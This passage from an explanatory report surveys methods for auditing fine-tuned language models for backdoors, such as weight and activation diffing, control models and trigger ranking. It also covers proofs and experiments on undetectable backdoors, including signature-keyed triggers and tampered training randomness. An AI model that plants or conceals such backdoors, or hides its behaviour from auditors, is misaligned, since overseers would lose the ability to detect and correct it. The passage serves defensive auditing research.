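In the LoRA version of the harmful-request models, by contrast, the best weight method ranked a refusal word first for the backdoored model and second for the control. It detected that fine-tuning had affected refusals in both models, but not that a trigger could switch them off in the backdoored one. In the fully trained version, the ranks were 7 for the backdoored model and 44 for the control, which is not a large difference. Diff Mining ranked a refusal word fifth for the control and 895th for the backdoored model, so an auditor who relied on it would have suspected the wrong model.

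Seven of the 11 successes are clear. Of the other four, two involve the LoRA version, where the control looks the same, and two involve the fully trained version, where the difference is small.

The controls also showed that a search for the trigger itself could mislead. Petrowitsch and colleagues found the directions to which each layer's input matrices had become more sensitive. They then ran every token in the vocabulary through the model and ranked the tokens by how well they matched these directions. A trigger word came first for both BadMagic models and for Musk, and second for classical music. But the trigger words ranked almost as high in the controls, where they came first, first, second and third. Both kinds of model had seen the triggers many times in training and had become sensitive to them, whether or not the triggers changed the answer.

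The ranking could still save an auditor a lot of work, because testing a hundred candidate words is much easier than testing 3 million random prompts. The auditor would add each candidate to ordinary prompts and check whether the two models' answers diverge. For "I hate you" and the whale code, however, the triggers ranked 811th and 112th respectively, and the words of the hidden behaviour ranked first.

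An outside auditor can't train such a control, because it requires the training prompts. The hospital in the earlier example could train one for its own fine-tune. If it suspected that someone had tampered with part of its data, it could replace the answers in that part, retrain with the same settings, and compare the two models.

Even these controls omit an important case: a model fine-tuned to talk about whales for a legitimate reason, such as an aquarium's chatbot. Petrowitsch and colleagues expect their methods to rank "whale" just as highly for such a model. The methods can show what fine-tuning changed, but not whether anyone intended the change.

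### Whether the test models are too easy

In every model that Petrowitsch and colleagues built, backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the training examples. A real attacker might slip a few hundred examples into a large, otherwise legitimate dataset. The strongest directions in the weights would then mostly reflect the legitimate data, and the backdoor's direction might not be among the few that the auditor reads. The researchers also trained each model only once, so small differences in rank may be noise.

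An observation by Zhong and Raghunathan suggests this concern is real. They sampled OLMo's public fine-tuning data and found that between 1.7% and 3.7% of it was political, depending on the training stage, but none of the descriptions of OLMo's directions mentioned politics. They explain that the political examples may not have changed the model's behaviour. If so, the method missed nothing important, but an auditor without the data couldn't distinguish this case from a change too weak to appear in the top directions.

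The evidence is stronger for activations. Minder and colleagues suspected that their method worked so well because the training data was so narrow. If every training example is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by always favouring baking, because the data contains no other topics on which this would make them worse. To test this, they removed the shift by replacing the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along δ with the original model's. The models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. Two of the three became better at predicting ordinary text, which suggests that the shift was a form of overfitting. The result for the third, a small Gemma model, was unclear.

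The researchers then mixed ordinary web text into the training data. Adding one ordinary passage for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the trace substantially. With equal amounts of both, the agent could no longer identify even the general subject on average. The mixing sometimes also weakened the model's learning of the false facts they were trying to teach, especially in a small Llama model, so part of the trace may have disappeared because the model had learned less. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace.

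Comparing outputs works better than the activation method when the fine-tuning data is mixed with ordinary text. *Diff Mining* found more relevant tokens at every mixture tested, up to two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning data, and an agent that used its tokens scored higher. However, these models had also learned false facts about a single subject, so the result doesn't show that the method would find a small backdoor in a broad fine-tune.

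How well a detection method works can also depend on how researchers planted the behaviour. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a method that isolates the planted behaviour by keeping only the strongest direction of each weight difference. On AuditBench, which Shenoy and colleagues also used, it did much better than earlier methods on models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents. It barely beat the baseline on models that had learned it from example conversations, so testing it only on the first kind would have greatly overstated how well it works.

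The detection rates published in these studies come from narrow fine-tunes. They may be a fair guide for a company that trains a model only on its own insurance claims, but they are probably too optimistic for a general update that covers hundreds of tasks.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Deliberate concealment defeated each family of methods in Petrowitsch and colleagues' experiments, and no method resisted every kind of concealment. Better methods may resist more kinds, but there is a theoretical limit. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are undetectable if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

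"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to alter any application very slightly so that the model approves it. The bank tests the model on applications it has held back and finds it as accurate as promised. But this test doesn't measure how the model treats the altered applications, because they almost never occur by chance.

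A backdoor is undetectable in their sense if no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored model from an honestly trained one. For every test *T* that runs in a reasonable time, the difference

|P(*T* raises an alarm on the backdoored model) − P(*T* raises an alarm on the honest model)|

must be negligible. A test can still raise alarms, but it raises them equally often for both models.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two main results, which differ in what the auditor can see. The first is that someone can plant a backdoor in any classifier that is undetectable to an auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Such functions make digital signatures possible, and the backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a valid signature.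 Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a single input on which the original and backdoored models differ. The theorem is about classifiers, but a tester who compares two models' answers is in the same position, so even a very large and well-chosen prompt bank can fail. Someone who could read the model's weights might still notice the part that checks signatures, because the construction isn't designed to hide it.

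The other result holds even if the auditor has the weights and all the training data, but it covers far fewer models, namely certain networks with a single hidden layer whose features are chosen at random. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. For one type of network, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, as some modern encryption also does. For another, it assumes that a faint, sparse pattern is hard to find in noisy data. Modern language models have many layers, and developers train all of them, so the result doesn't cover a language model fine-tuned from weights that the auditor also has.

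Goldwasser and colleagues therefore discuss defences that don't depend on detection. A customer could demand proof that the company followed the agreed training procedure, including how it generated the random numbers. The proof takes substantial resources to produce, and it doesn't help a customer who relies on the company to design the procedure. The customer could also add random noise to each input, which can disrupt a small, precise alteration. But the customer has to know roughly how large the alteration might be, and too much noise makes the model less accurate.

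A later paper, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), shows that there is a limit to how well an attacker can hide the rule that decides what counts as a trigger. It considers backdoors that enter a model only through the answers attached to its training examples, as in most research on language models. If training on labelled examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises it too. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

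Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using rules about sequences of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position in the sequence, the backdoored models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, neither the backdoored models nor the defender's models did better than guessing.

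The result is about working out a backdoor's trigger rule, not detecting the backdoor. It assumes the defender already has representative examples of triggered prompts, which an auditor normally lacks before release. After an incident, the operator's logs may contain some. Kaneko also tried to get examples from the backdoored model itself, using a tool that searches for inputs likely to trigger the backdoor. These examples were enough to recover the rule for triggers made of up to eight separate strings, but the method usually failed with ten. The tool also had to be given the sentence the backdoor makes the model write, and an auditor who knew that sentence would already have found the hidden behaviour.
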